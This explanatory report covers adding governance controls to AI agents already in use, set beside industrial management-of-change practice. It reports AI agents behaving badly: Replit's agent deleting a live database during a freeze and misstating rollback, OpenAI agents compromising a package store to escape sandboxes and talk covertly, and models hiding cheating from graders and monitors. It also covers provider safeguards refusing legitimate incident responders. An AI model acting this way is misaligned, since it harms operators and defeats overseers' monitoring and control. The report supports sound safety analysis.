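# Adding governance controls to AI agents already in use when their possible actions are not fully known

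## What does it mean to add controls to an agent already in use?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Organisations already use agents for jobs such as processing documents, answering customers and writing code for live products, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government. When an agent causes damage, its owner can switch it off for good. Often, though, the owner wants to keep the agent and add a control, such as a limit on what it can access, a monitor that watches it, or a requirement that a person approve certain steps.

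Adding controls to an agent already in use is a retrofit. Engineers have retrofitted chemical plants and aircraft for decades, and their methods for doing it safely start from a description of the system that a team can go through part by part. But nobody has a complete description of what an agent can do when it can run commands on a computer, browse the web or log in to other systems.

### How an agent works

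An agent works in a loop. The operator (the person or organisation running the agent) gives an instruction in ordinary language. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model that instruction and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with text. If that text is a tool call (the name of a tool plus its arguments, such as a database query), the harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces another call or a final answer. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent from an ordinary prompt by this loop, because it lets the system change its approach in response to the previous step.

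A model on its own only produces text, so it can change things only through its surroundings. The harness determines which calls go through, and it can hold some back until a person approves them. Credentials (passwords, keys, accounts) determine what other systems will accept. A database will run a valid command that comes with a valid password, regardless of who or what sent it. The environment provides the other means of acting, such as files, installed programs, network connections and scheduled jobs, and it changes as the agent works. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026), a Columbia University post about software for saving and restoring an agent's surroundings, points out that after a few steps the state involved extends beyond database tables into the wider computing environment.

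Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the sequence of steps an agent takes an execution path. The path isn't fixed in advance, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ, and they have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. They also argue that harm often comes from the sequence of steps. Reading a customer database is innocuous and so is sending an email, but emailing an outsider straight after reading the database may be a leak, and anyone who checks each step separately will miss it.

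### A hypothetical retailer

A hypothetical online retailer has an agent that reads support tickets, reads and writes the order database, sends email, and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) inside a container (a partly isolated computing environment). A checkout fault duplicates some orders, and a manager tells the agent to remove the duplicates. The agent writes a short script that treats two orders as duplicates when the customer, product and day match. The script also deletes valid second orders from customers who meant to buy the same product twice, and staff find out when those customers write to ask where their parcels are. At the meeting that follows, the first proposal is to block delete commands.

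To judge that proposal, the people in the meeting need to know which actions they are talking about. A reachable action is anything the agent could bring about from its present position, whether or not anyone intended or foresaw it. A permitted action is one that the operator has authorised. An observed action is one that appears in the agent's records. The word "permissions" blurs all of these together, and for the retailer's agent they lie well apart:

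| What the agent might do | Reachable? | Permitted? | Observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a ticket about a late parcel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a valid order while removing duplicates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change a delivery address from inside a script, at a customer's request | Yes | Yes | No: the log shows only that a script ran |
| Email the whole order table to an outside address | Yes | No | No: it has not happened |
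| Refund a customer through a payment system to which the agent has no access | No | Yes | No |

The deletion is hard to classify. The manager authorised the agent to remove duplicates but not valid orders, yet the agent's database account allowed it to delete both, because the account's permissions apply to a table regardless of what the manager intended. The limits of the authorisation were also unclear, since nobody had defined a duplicate. The refund shows the opposite mismatch, in which the operator has authorised something the agent cannot do.

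An incident review naturally starts from the observed set, because those are the actions on record. The retailer can count the deletions in its logs, but a missing log entry does not show that the agent was unable to do something, and for scripts it does not even show that the agent did not do it. The retailer also cannot list the full reachable set, because a shell will run any program the agent writes. Kaptein and colleagues describe the possible behaviours of agents that execute code as "potentially unbounded". They add that most agents in companies do not have unconstrained code execution, so as of March 2026 the retailer's agent was one of the harder cases.

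### Losses, hazards and controls

Safety engineers distinguish losses from hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system want to prevent, such as a retailer's customer paying for goods and never receiving them. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Here the hazard is an agent with write access to live orders following a rule that does not distinguish duplicate orders from repeat purchases. The hazard is present even on a day when nobody buys the same thing twice and no loss follows.

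A safeguard is anything that prevents a hazard, keeps it from turning into a loss, or makes the loss smaller. A governance control is a rule, technical limit, monitor or approval step that constrains what an agent does or makes someone answerable for it. Some measures are both, but not all. A nightly backup of the order database is a safeguard, but it doesn't constrain the agent. A rule that a named manager must review the agent's log every Friday is a governance control, but the review comes too late to prevent the loss of parcels that went missing earlier in the week.

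Blocking delete commands is a governance control aimed at one observed action. The hazard remains because the agent would still have write access to live orders and would still apply the faulty rule. It could mark a valid order as cancelled instead of deleting it, and the customer would be no better off.

Microsoft's *Retrofit Governance onto an Existing Agent* proposes something similar to the retailer example. It is a ten-minute tutorial for people with an agent "already running in production". The reader wraps the agent in about ten lines of code and writes a file of forbidden text patterns, including "DROP TABLE", "TRUNCATE" and "DELETE FROM", which are database commands that destroy data. A default rule allows everything else. The reader then tests two forbidden inputs, which are blocked, and a harmless one, which is allowed, and reads that "your agent is now governed".

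The tutorial's code checks the request to the agent before the loop starts, but not the commands the agent then writes. A manager's message asking to remove duplicate orders contains none of the forbidden patterns, so it would pass, and the check would have given no protection against what happened at the retailer. The tutorial does provide an audit trail, which many running agents may lack, and it is an introduction to a larger toolkit.

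### Why a retrofit is harder than a control designed in from the start

If the retailer had thought about duplicates before launch, it could have withheld write access to the order table and given the agent a narrow tool that flags suspected duplicates for a person to check. Adding that tool later is fairly easy, but removing the write access is hard because by then people depend on what the agent does with it. Support staff may have stopped working nights because the agent answers tickets until morning. Any control that slows the agent or narrows its work now makes work harder for colleagues who had no part in the incident.

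Other systems also adapt to the agent. Suppose the warehouse software has started reading a status field that the agent fills in, and the finance team's weekly report uses a table that one of the agent's scripts creates. Nobody designed these dependencies, so no design document records them. A retrofit that stops the agent from writing this data would halt the warehouse, and the engineer who made the change would learn of the dependency only after that happened.

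The records that might have revealed all this are partial, because whoever set up the logging did so before the incident and for other purposes. A log of tool calls, for example, shows that a script ran but not which rows it changed. Rerunning the task is a poor substitute because the agent may take a different path. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that no one can verify an agent's behaviour at design time, because it has no single behaviour. An investigator faces the same difficulty after an incident. They also warn that restrictions added later can push an agent onto paths that nobody anticipated. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so the warning is a reason to look for such effects but doesn't indicate how common they are.

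### What counts as "in use"

An agent is in use when somebody relies on its work. This includes agents sold to customers, agents that a company runs only for its own staff, and agents in an AI laboratory's training and testing, where researchers and release schedules depend on the runs continuing. Who can add a control varies among these cases. A company that builds and runs its own agent can change any part of it, while a customer who rents an agent can usually change only the instructions and some settings, and must wait for the vendor to change the rest.

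The best documented cases of 2026 come from laboratory training and testing, often with the product's safeguards switched off. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Such cases are good evidence about what agents can reach with given tools and credentials, how a particular barrier failed, and how an organisation behaved afterwards. They are poor evidence about how often agents in customer products, such as a retailer's support agent, will do anything similar, because a test may direct the agent to attack computer systems and remove the filters that would normally refuse. In other respects the customer product may be worse off, since a retailer may lack a laboratory's specialists and its strong reasons to keep detailed records.

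### Replit, July 2025

In one commercial case, both the damage and the controls that followed are publicly documented. The company Replit offers an agent that builds and runs web applications for people who describe what they want in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved state, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The application was a demonstration, as heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* noted, although the data was real.

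Press accounts of the cause rely on the agent's own output, generated under questioning, which said it had panicked at empty query results. That output is no substitute for a log, and the same agent had been wrong about the rollback. The database setup explains more. Replit used one database for preview, testing and live operation, so an agent working on a draft could reach the customer's real data. The freeze existed only as an instruction, so the agent could still delete live data. Lemkin's company says in SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* that it repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

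Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a public post, which NDTV reproduced. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production (live) ones "to prevent this categorically". He also promised a refund, a postmortem and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. Fortune also lists improvements to rollback. In its changelog of 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation. SaaStr had blamed the false statement about rollback partly on the agent's lack of this access.

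These controls act at different points. The separation prevents the agent from changing live data directly. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because if it deletes a column or table in the development database, that change carries over to the live one when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only once the user approves, so protection against indirect changes depends on the user's attention, and Masad's "categorically" applies only to direct ones. Rollback does not restrict what the agent can do, but it reduces the loss. By default it does not touch the database, and Replit provides a separate procedure for restoring live data. SaaStr judged that the planning mode would not truly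 enforce the freeze Lemkin had wanted.

Replit also introduced the separation in stages. It started with a test version for new applications and planned to extend it to everyone later, so existing applications kept the old arrangement in the meantime. Some of these had dependencies that a new application would not have. Under Replit's older database system, copying an application also copied its database connection, so two published applications could use the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026 and offers a repair guide for owners whose published application stopped working or lost access to its data.

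## How does safety engineering manage changes made after an incident?

When a chemical plant adds a valve or an alarm after an accident, the addition goes through the same procedure as any other change to the plant, which engineers call management of change. Someone describes the proposed change, a team analyses it, a manager authorises it, and staff check the result before the plant restarts. This is done mainly because a fix, even a safeguard, can introduce a new danger. The Joint Research Centre's *Management of Change* (2017), guidance for people who inspect hazardous sites in the European Union, defines the aim as ensuring that a change introduces no unforeseen hazard and does not unknowingly increase the risk from a known one.

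United States law requires the procedure at plants that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the employer must begin investigating a catastrophic release or a near miss within 48 hours. The investigators report the contributing factors and their recommendations, and the employer must promptly resolve each recommendation and document how. If a recommendation involves altering equipment, chemicals, technology or procedures, the employer must also follow the rule's paragraph on management of change when carrying it out.

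### The steps, applied to one valve

Suppose a plant pumps a flammable solvent from a storage tank into a smaller feed tank. An operator watches the level and, when the feed tank is nearly full, stops the pump and closes a valve by hand. One night the operator leaves to deal with another alarm, and the tank overflows. The solvent doesn't catch fire. The investigators recommend replacing the hand valve with an automatic one that closes when a sensor detects a high level.

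The plant's procedure must deal with five matters before anyone fits the valve:

1. The technical basis. An engineer explains why the valve should work, for example how fast it closes and whether its seals withstand the solvent.
2. The effect on safety and health. This is where hazard analysis comes in.
3. Changes to operating procedures. Operators no longer close the valve themselves, but they need to know what to do if it sticks.
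4. The time period. The plant decides whether the change is permanent and, if not, when it ends.
5. Authorisation. Somebody with the authority to refuse has to approve the change.

The rule does not specify who that person is. A non-mandatory appendix suggests matching the effort to the change, so a minor, well-understood change may only need an authorised person to review a checklist, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

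Before the affected part of the plant restarts, the employer must inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, including maintenance staff and contractors. The employer must also update the plant's safety information and operating procedures. An outdated drawing that still shows a hand valve, for example, will mislead the next team that uses it to plan a change.

If the modification is significant enough to change the recorded safety information, as the new valve does, the plant also needs a pre-startup safety review. Before any solvent flows, the reviewers confirm that the installed equipment matches the design, that there are adequate procedures for operation, maintenance and emergencies, that the management-of-change requirements have been met, and that every operator has completed training. The Joint Research Centre recommends also checking at this stage whether the change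 has had its intended effect and whether any additional hazard has become visible. The reviewers could test the valve by filling the feed tank with water and watching whether the valve closes. A manager gives final authorisation only after the review is complete.

### Which changes are exempt

If the old hand valve had just worn out, a mechanic could have replaced it without any of these steps. The US Code of Federal Regulations exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as one that satisfies the design specification. The European guidance is a little stricter, since its examples of changes include fitting a part that is not identical to the original. A valve from another manufacturer that meets the specification might therefore be exempt under the US rule but count as a change under the European guidance. Under either definition, the mechanic has to know what the original design called for.

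Adjustments within set limits are exempt too. An operator may raise a temperature within its permitted range, but going outside the range requires a review. The US appendix also counts revisions to computer programs and alterations to alarms as changes, so a plant can't exempt a software revision as an adjustment.

Practitioners disagree about how much analysis a small change needs. Olsen (2021), a process safety consultant, argues in *Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment for Smaller Changes* that every small change to a process should, without exception, go through the company's standard hazard analysis rather than a lighter method, but with a smaller team and a shorter meeting. For a single component, the meeting may take less than an hour or two. Olsen also warns against screening forms that ask whether a change could introduce hazards, because the person filling in the form can't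 know that before the analysis is done. A better form asks about physical facts, such as whether the change affects the process. This seems right, and it weakens the appendix's suggestion that a checklist may be enough for a "minor" change, since people often need the analysis to discover that a change was not minor.

### Temporary and emergency changes

Temporary changes need the same analysis as permanent ones, even if the change is only a hose that bypasses a broken pipe for a weekend. The US appendix warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and the pipe that failed in the 1974 Flixborough explosion in England was a temporary bypass. Temporary changes also tend to stay in place once people get used to them, so the appendix recommends setting a time limit, monitoring it, and using the management-of-change procedure to make sure the plant returns to its original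 condition.

Under the Joint Research Centre's more detailed conditions, a plant needs fresh approval to extend the time limit on a temporary change. After a fixed number of extensions, it must either remove the change or document it as permanent. Somebody must check that the plant observes the limit. When the change ends, staff formally verify that the plant has either returned to the old arrangement or moved to a new one that has been through the full procedure.

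An emergency may leave no time for analysis, as when a worker has to clamp a leaking pipe. The US chemical rule deals with this mainly by requiring employers to write emergency shutdown steps in advance and assign the shutdown to qualified operators. The Joint Research Centre also says sites should plan for foreseeable emergencies, such as a power loss, but adds that the procedure should have special provisions for unforeseen ones.

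*Backfitting*, the rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations on new requirements for existing nuclear plants, allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to act before documenting its evaluation if it has to impose a requirement immediately. The evaluation must still state the objectives, the reasons, and the grounds for using the exception. A chemical plant could similarly treat its clamp as a temporary change, with a short deadline by which a team either approves it or has it replaced.

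### How a HAZOP works

The US chemical rule accepts several methods of hazard analysis, and one of the best known is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides the plant into parts, such as a length of pipe with its pump and valves, and states what each part is meant to do. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. Each combination that makes physical sense is a deviation, and the team works out what could cause it and what would follow. The rule requires the team to include someone with experience of the particular process and someone who knows the method.

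Here is one complete row for the hypothetical solvent line, written out vertically:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Line from the solvent pump to the feed tank, including the new automatic valve |
| Design intent | Deliver 10 cubic metres of solvent an hour until the feed tank is 80% full, then stop |
| Deviation | No flow while the pump is running |
| Cause | The automatic valve closes at 80%, but nothing stops the pump |
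| Consequence | The pump churns the trapped solvent and heats it; the pump's seal fails; solvent leaks and may ignite |
| Safeguard | Low-flow alarm (flow sensor FT-1, alarm FAL-1), after which an operator stops the pump by hand |
| Action | Connect the valve to the pump so that closing the one stops the other; instrument engineer to complete and test before start-up |

The operator used to do two things when the tank was full, and the new valve does only one of them. The investigators missed this because they were thinking about overflow. A team using even the simple guide word "no" finds the problem, because they have to consider what happens when the flow stops, including when it stops on purpose. The existing safeguard is also weak, because it relies on an operator being free to respond, and on the night of the spill the operator was busy elsewhere.

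The team then tries the other guide words. "Reverse flow", for example, prompts the team to ask whether solvent could run back through the stopped pump if the valve sticks open. The study ends when the team has done this for every part that the change affects. Olsen recommends listing every component of a safeguard by its tag number, as in the row's entry for the alarm. Anyone who later wants to replace sensor FT-1 can then search for its tag to see which dangers it guards against.

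### The order of preference among safeguards

When a team has several ways to deal with a hazard, safety engineers generally prefer to remove it. If they can't, they look for a physical or automatic safeguard, and they rely on procedures last. *Understand Process Hazards to Manage Change Safely*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), similarly distinguishes eliminating a hazard from adding safeguards that prevent an accident or limit the damage.

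At the solvent plant, the company could remove the fire hazard by switching to a solvent that doesn't burn. It could reduce the hazard by keeping less solvent on site. An automatic valve connected to the pump is an engineered safeguard against overflow, and a wall around the tank would contain a spill if the valve failed. The last option in the order is to instruct operators never to leave the tank while it is filling.

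The order reflects what each measure needs to work. A solvent that can't burn needs no attention, while a valve needs maintenance and testing. An instruction works only if the operator remembers it and has nothing more urgent to do, so it would probably have failed on the night of the spill. The order is only a default, because the highest-ranked measure is often the most disruptive one in a plant that is already running. Introducing a new solvent would be a much larger change than fitting a valve and would need its own hazard analysis, and the solvent might be poisonous.

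For chemical plants, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the hazard analysis to cover engineering controls, administrative controls (such as procedures and permits), and the consequences if these controls fail, but it does not rank the options. Only the non-mandatory appendix mentions reducing the hazard at its source. It suggests that smaller businesses in particular might order smaller shipments, or store the chemical in separate places so that one leak can't set off another.

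### Nuclear plants and electronic safety systems

The chemical rule lets the company decide whether to make a change, but American nuclear plants have less freedom. Each has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents its engineers have evaluated and the methods they used. Under the federal regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), the operator may make a change without the NRC's prior approval only if the change does not alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence and meets none of eight criteria.

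Under four of the criteria, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in how often an evaluated accident happens, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or how serious the consequences of either would be. Under two more, it must not make possible an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result, from any evaluated before. The remaining two cover the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the report's methods of analysis. If the company concludes that it doesn't need approval, it must keep a written evaluation explaining why.

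The backfitting rule (10 CFR 50.109) applies when the NRC wants to require a change at an existing plant. The NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. Its analysis may consider the cost of shutting the plant down for the work and any effect the added complexity would have on safety. The cost test does not apply if the plant needs the change to comply with its licence or to reach adequate protection of the public. If the change is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must require it and may consider cost only in choosing among ways to make it.

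The rule on plant changes may soon become more permissive. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed letting companies use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in risk is no more than minimal. Companies could also change some analysis methods without prior review if they checked their models through an approved programme. The estimates would supplement the existing analysis, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, which also reports that the NRC's chairman expected the Commission to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

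IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as the sensor and controller that close the solvent valve, requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies such a system. The analysts work out which hazards the modification could affect and how it would affect the system's ability to perform its safety functions. If it has an effect, the engineers return to the appropriate earlier stage of development and redo the work from there. Raising the solvent valve's closing point from 80% to 90% takes seconds, but the engineers would have to check again whether the valve closes before the tank overflows. A related American standard, quoted in the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*, requires procedures to "initiate, document, review, implement and approve" such changes and again exempts replacements in kind.

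### The Anacortes refinery fire

These procedures are easiest to follow for planned modifications. In November 1998, a storm left workers at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, with a problem that their instructions didn't cover. They changed how they did a job in response, and six people died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2001 bulletin *Management of Change* describes the incident.

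The refinery heated tar-like oil in drums several storeys high, where it turned into coke, a coal-like solid. Workers normally cooled a full drum with steam and then water before opening it. The storm cut the power when one drum was about 7% full, and the refinery had no steam for about 12 hours. By the time steam returned, oil had hardened in the pipes and blocked the usual route into the drum.

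The same unit had a partly filled drum in 1996. Workers added water, and when they opened the drum, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended writing procedures for partly filled drums, but nobody finished them. With that incident in mind, the supervisor in 1998 told the night shift not to add water and to let the drum stand.

The next morning he met the operators to decide what to do. No engineer attended. The bottom of the drum felt cool, and sensors on its outer surface read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. The group concluded that the drum was safe to open if they first injected some steam through a hose. They kept the number of people nearby to a minimum, and the workers who removed the bolts wore breathing apparatus in case of toxic fumes. When an operator lowered the bottom of the drum, hot vapour escaped and burst into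 flames.

Only the tar next to the drum's walls had cooled. It had insulated the core, where heat was still breaking down oil and building up pressure. A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, but it had been standing for less than two days.

The Board concluded that a team with experience in operations, safety procedures and engineering calculations could have prevented the fire by treating the plan as a change. A hazard analysis would probably have exposed the limits of the temperature readings. The Board recommended that companies apply management of change to abnormal situations and departures from normal procedure as well as to new equipment. It also pointed out that the staff had time to ask for help because this was not an emergency. The Board's bulletins do not review every cause of an accident, and any claim about what a better team would have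 noticed relies on hindsight. But the gap between two days and several weeks is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on the team having unusual foresight.

Consulting experts is not enough if the plan changes after they leave. In the bulletin's other case, from October 1998, sludge blocked the outlet of a reaction vessel at the CONDEA Vista plant in Baltimore. A chemist tested the sludge, an engineer made calculations, and they recommended dissolving it with water. After they had gone home, two supervisors agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam, and one left a one-line instruction for the night shift. The night shift injected steam continuously, and the vessel exploded, injuring four people. The experts' plan also had weaknesses, since the temperature sensor they relied on sat in a stagnant pipe and gave misleading readings.

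After the Anacortes fire, Equilon moved the controls that lower the bottom of a drum so that workers could stand farther away. This engineered safeguard protects people even when they misjudge the temperature. The remedy left unfinished since 1996 was a written procedure. Procedures are less preferred than engineered safeguards, but the Board thought this one might also have made the fire less likely.

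### What the methods need to know

All of these methods depend on a description of the plant. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a chemical company to compile this description before it starts the hazard analysis, including diagrams of the pipes and instruments and safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature and pressure. If the original technical information no longer exists, the company may reconstruct it alongside the analysis, which is feasible because engineers can follow the pipes and draw them. A HAZOP also needs a stated intent for each part, because the team looks for deviations from that intent, and a finite set of parts so that the team can finish. The nuclear test for an accident "of a different type" can be applied only with a record of the types already evaluated. At Anacortes, the staff had no written limits for deciding when a partly filled drum was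 safe to open.

An AI agent with a shell lacks much of this. A diagram of the online retailer's agent could show the order database and the email account, but the agent also writes new scripts as it works, which no team has examined. Guide words are much harder to apply to a purpose such as "answer support tickets" than to a flow of ten cubic metres an hour. The retailer can set limits only on quantities it has thought to measure, such as emails sent per hour. It can still give a reason for a change, set an expiry date, name an approver and train its staff. The difficult step is analysing how the change affects safety, which the approver needs to know to make a sound decision.

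## How can a new safeguard create a new hazard?

The automatic valve at the solvent plant prevented overflows but created a new hazard at the pump. A new safeguard can also block something people later need, cut off an existing protection, or push an activity onto another route. Using a monitor during training can also teach an AI model to avoid the monitor.

### Cockpit doors and Germanwings flight 9525

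After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that an intruder could not force open. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French investigators, on the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 includes a history of these doors. In the United States, a team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants considered how a stronger door might affect safety. They judged its risks small compared with the risk of someone breaking into the cockpit, and the regulator agreed.

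On the Airbus A320 that crashed, a crew member who wanted to enter the cockpit typed a code that sounded a buzzer inside, and a pilot moved a switch to unlock the door. The designers also included an emergency code in case the pilots were unconscious. It sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. A pilot could cancel the request by moving the switch to LOCK, which also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could repeat this as often as necessary. Without this override, a hijacker who had the emergency code could have entered the cockpit.

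On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise. Half a minute later the co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100. He kept the door locked. The cockpit recorder picked up the buzzer, intercom calls, knocking and, in the last two minutes, violent blows on the door. All 150 people on board died. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concluded that the reinforced door, which was designed to keep attackers out, had made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the crash.

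The door worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that the person at the switch could be trusted and that the person outside might be dangerous. On this flight, the reverse was true. A similar crash had killed 33 people in November 2013. The captain of a LAM flight over Namibia was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot was set to descend to the ground, and the recorder again picked up knocking from people trying to get in.

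### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had to work out from its logs what the agents had done. The attack involved more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), so the staff wanted an AI model to help with the analysis. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

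Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Fortune, 2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the company could run it on its own machines without an outside provider's filters. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and the logs, which contained stolen credentials, stayed within the company. The refusals therefore seem to have done little harm, mainly because Hugging Face had an alternative, unlike the people locked out of the Germanwings cockpit, who had no other way in.

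In both cases, people need the blocked function only in an emergency, so ordinary use would not have revealed the problem. Few customers have a reason to paste thousands of attack commands into a model until somebody attacks them. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered a verified way for legitimate investigators to get past the safeguards. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the incident.

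An emergency exception helps only if it is set up beforehand, and it needs its own protection because an attacker can claim to be an investigator. That protection can create a new hazard, as it did with the cockpit door. The emergency code was meant to open the locked door, and the LOCK switch let someone in the cockpit block the code if it was misused, but the co-pilot who controlled the switch was himself the threat.

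### The added valves at Geismar

A change can also disable a protection that the people making the change have not thought about. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) traces an explosion at a plant in Geismar, Louisiana, to valves that the owner, Williams, had added 12 years earlier.

The plant used two heat exchangers, called reboilers, to heat propane for a distillation column. In the original design, both stayed open to the column, so the pressure relief valve on top of the column protected them too. But the reboilers clogged over time, and the plant had to stop the column to clean them. In 2001, Williams fitted valves that let staff shut off one reboiler and clean it while the other kept working. The purpose of this retrofit was to avoid shutdowns, and it did not follow an accident. But closing the new valves also cut the reboiler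 off from the column's relief valve.

By June 2013, one reboiler had been on standby for 16 months. Liquid propane had got into it, perhaps through a leaking valve, and it had no instrument to detect this. A supervisor investigating a drop in the flow of hot water probably opened the standby reboiler's water valves. The propane heated up and expanded with nowhere to go, and about three minutes later the vessel burst. Two people died and 167 reported injuries.

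Williams carried out a management-of-change review only after the plant was running with the new valves. Six departments filled in a checklist. Their answers were mostly about the valves' documents and maintenance, and indicated that the valves did not need to be sealed open. The CSB calls this a "focus-on-the-new-equipment-only" approach. The valves served their purpose, but closing one could endanger the vessel behind it.

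Williams later tried to add a safeguard, but that also went wrong. In 2006 a hazard analysis team noticed that the reboilers might lack pressure relief and recommended locking open at least one valve on each. The contractor leading the analysis wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. Staff locked open a valve only on the reboiler in use, and in 2010 the recommendation was marked complete in the company's tracking system. Nobody put this change through a management-of-change review. The next hazard analysis, in 2011, relied on the tracking system and listed locked-open valves on both reboilers as existing safeguards. Checking the standby reboiler would have shown that its valves were closed.

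According to the CSB, a relief valve on each reboiler would have been a better choice, partly because it would have been harder to install incorrectly. This fits the usual order of preference among safeguards.

### Blocked routes and impossible tasks

An agent can respond to a new safeguard by trying something else. If the safeguard blocks the only permitted way to finish a task, an agent whose training has made it persistent may look for a way that nobody permitted.

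OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. In May 2026, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files on Google Drive, which it could not get because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended to set an impossible task. The agent worked on it for a long time, then tried to reach the internet by compromising an internal store of software packages, one of the few services it could reach. The attempt failed, but other agents later succeeded by a similar method.

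In July, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They had turned the package store into an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model across many attempts, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

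This is a correlation, since OpenAI did not randomly make some of a set of similar tasks impossible. Unsolved tasks are harder than the others, and agents probably spend longer on them. OpenAI separately found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board, so some of the effect may come from having more time to explore. Messages may also have attracted other agents working on the same task. Unsolved tasks are also not necessarily impossible. ExploitGym says that some tasks may be impossible, but others may just be beyond current models.

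The figures support the claim that agents are more likely to go out of bounds when they cannot finish a task. They do not show that blocking internet access caused the trouble in July, because a task can be unsolvable for other reasons. In the spreadsheet case, the block itself made the task impossible, but that is a single case.

Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from its own incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises organisations that test its unreleased models to confirm beforehand that every task is solvable in principle, because agents will often look for other ways to complete a task when a target is offline or the task can't be completed. Similarly, when an operator adds a block to a working agent, somebody should check which of the agent's regular tasks it can still finish.

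Agents in customer products may be much less prone to attacking infrastructure. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to do so during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and harness of a commercial product. OpenAI ran those experiments on its own product after the incident, so they are weak evidence about other companies' agents.

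### Monitors used during training

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a developer adds a monitor that lowers the score whenever it detects cheating, training rewards both honest work and cheating that the monitor misses. The monitor will raise fewer alarms as training goes on, but the developer can't tell from this whether the model is cheating less or hiding it better.

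The risk is greatest when the monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. If the score depends on that text, the model can improve its score by writing more innocent-looking text without changing its behavior. Anthropic says it tries hard not to train on chain of thought because it is concerned that this teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning, but it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and during the overhaul it added technical measures to make such accidents less likely.

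Anthropic faced the same problem after the summer's incidents. It built a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) to detect when a model tries to escape from a test environment. During evaluations, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For training, Anthropic built a similar classifier, "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring", but it does not give details of the modification. One way to do this is to keep the classifier's output out of the training score, so that training does not reward the model for avoiding detection.

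Anthropic describes evasion as a concern but does not say how often it happens. Anthropic and OpenAI have both seen related behaviour. In February 2026, an Anthropic model in training kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and the company discarded three days of training. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their output to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, and it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

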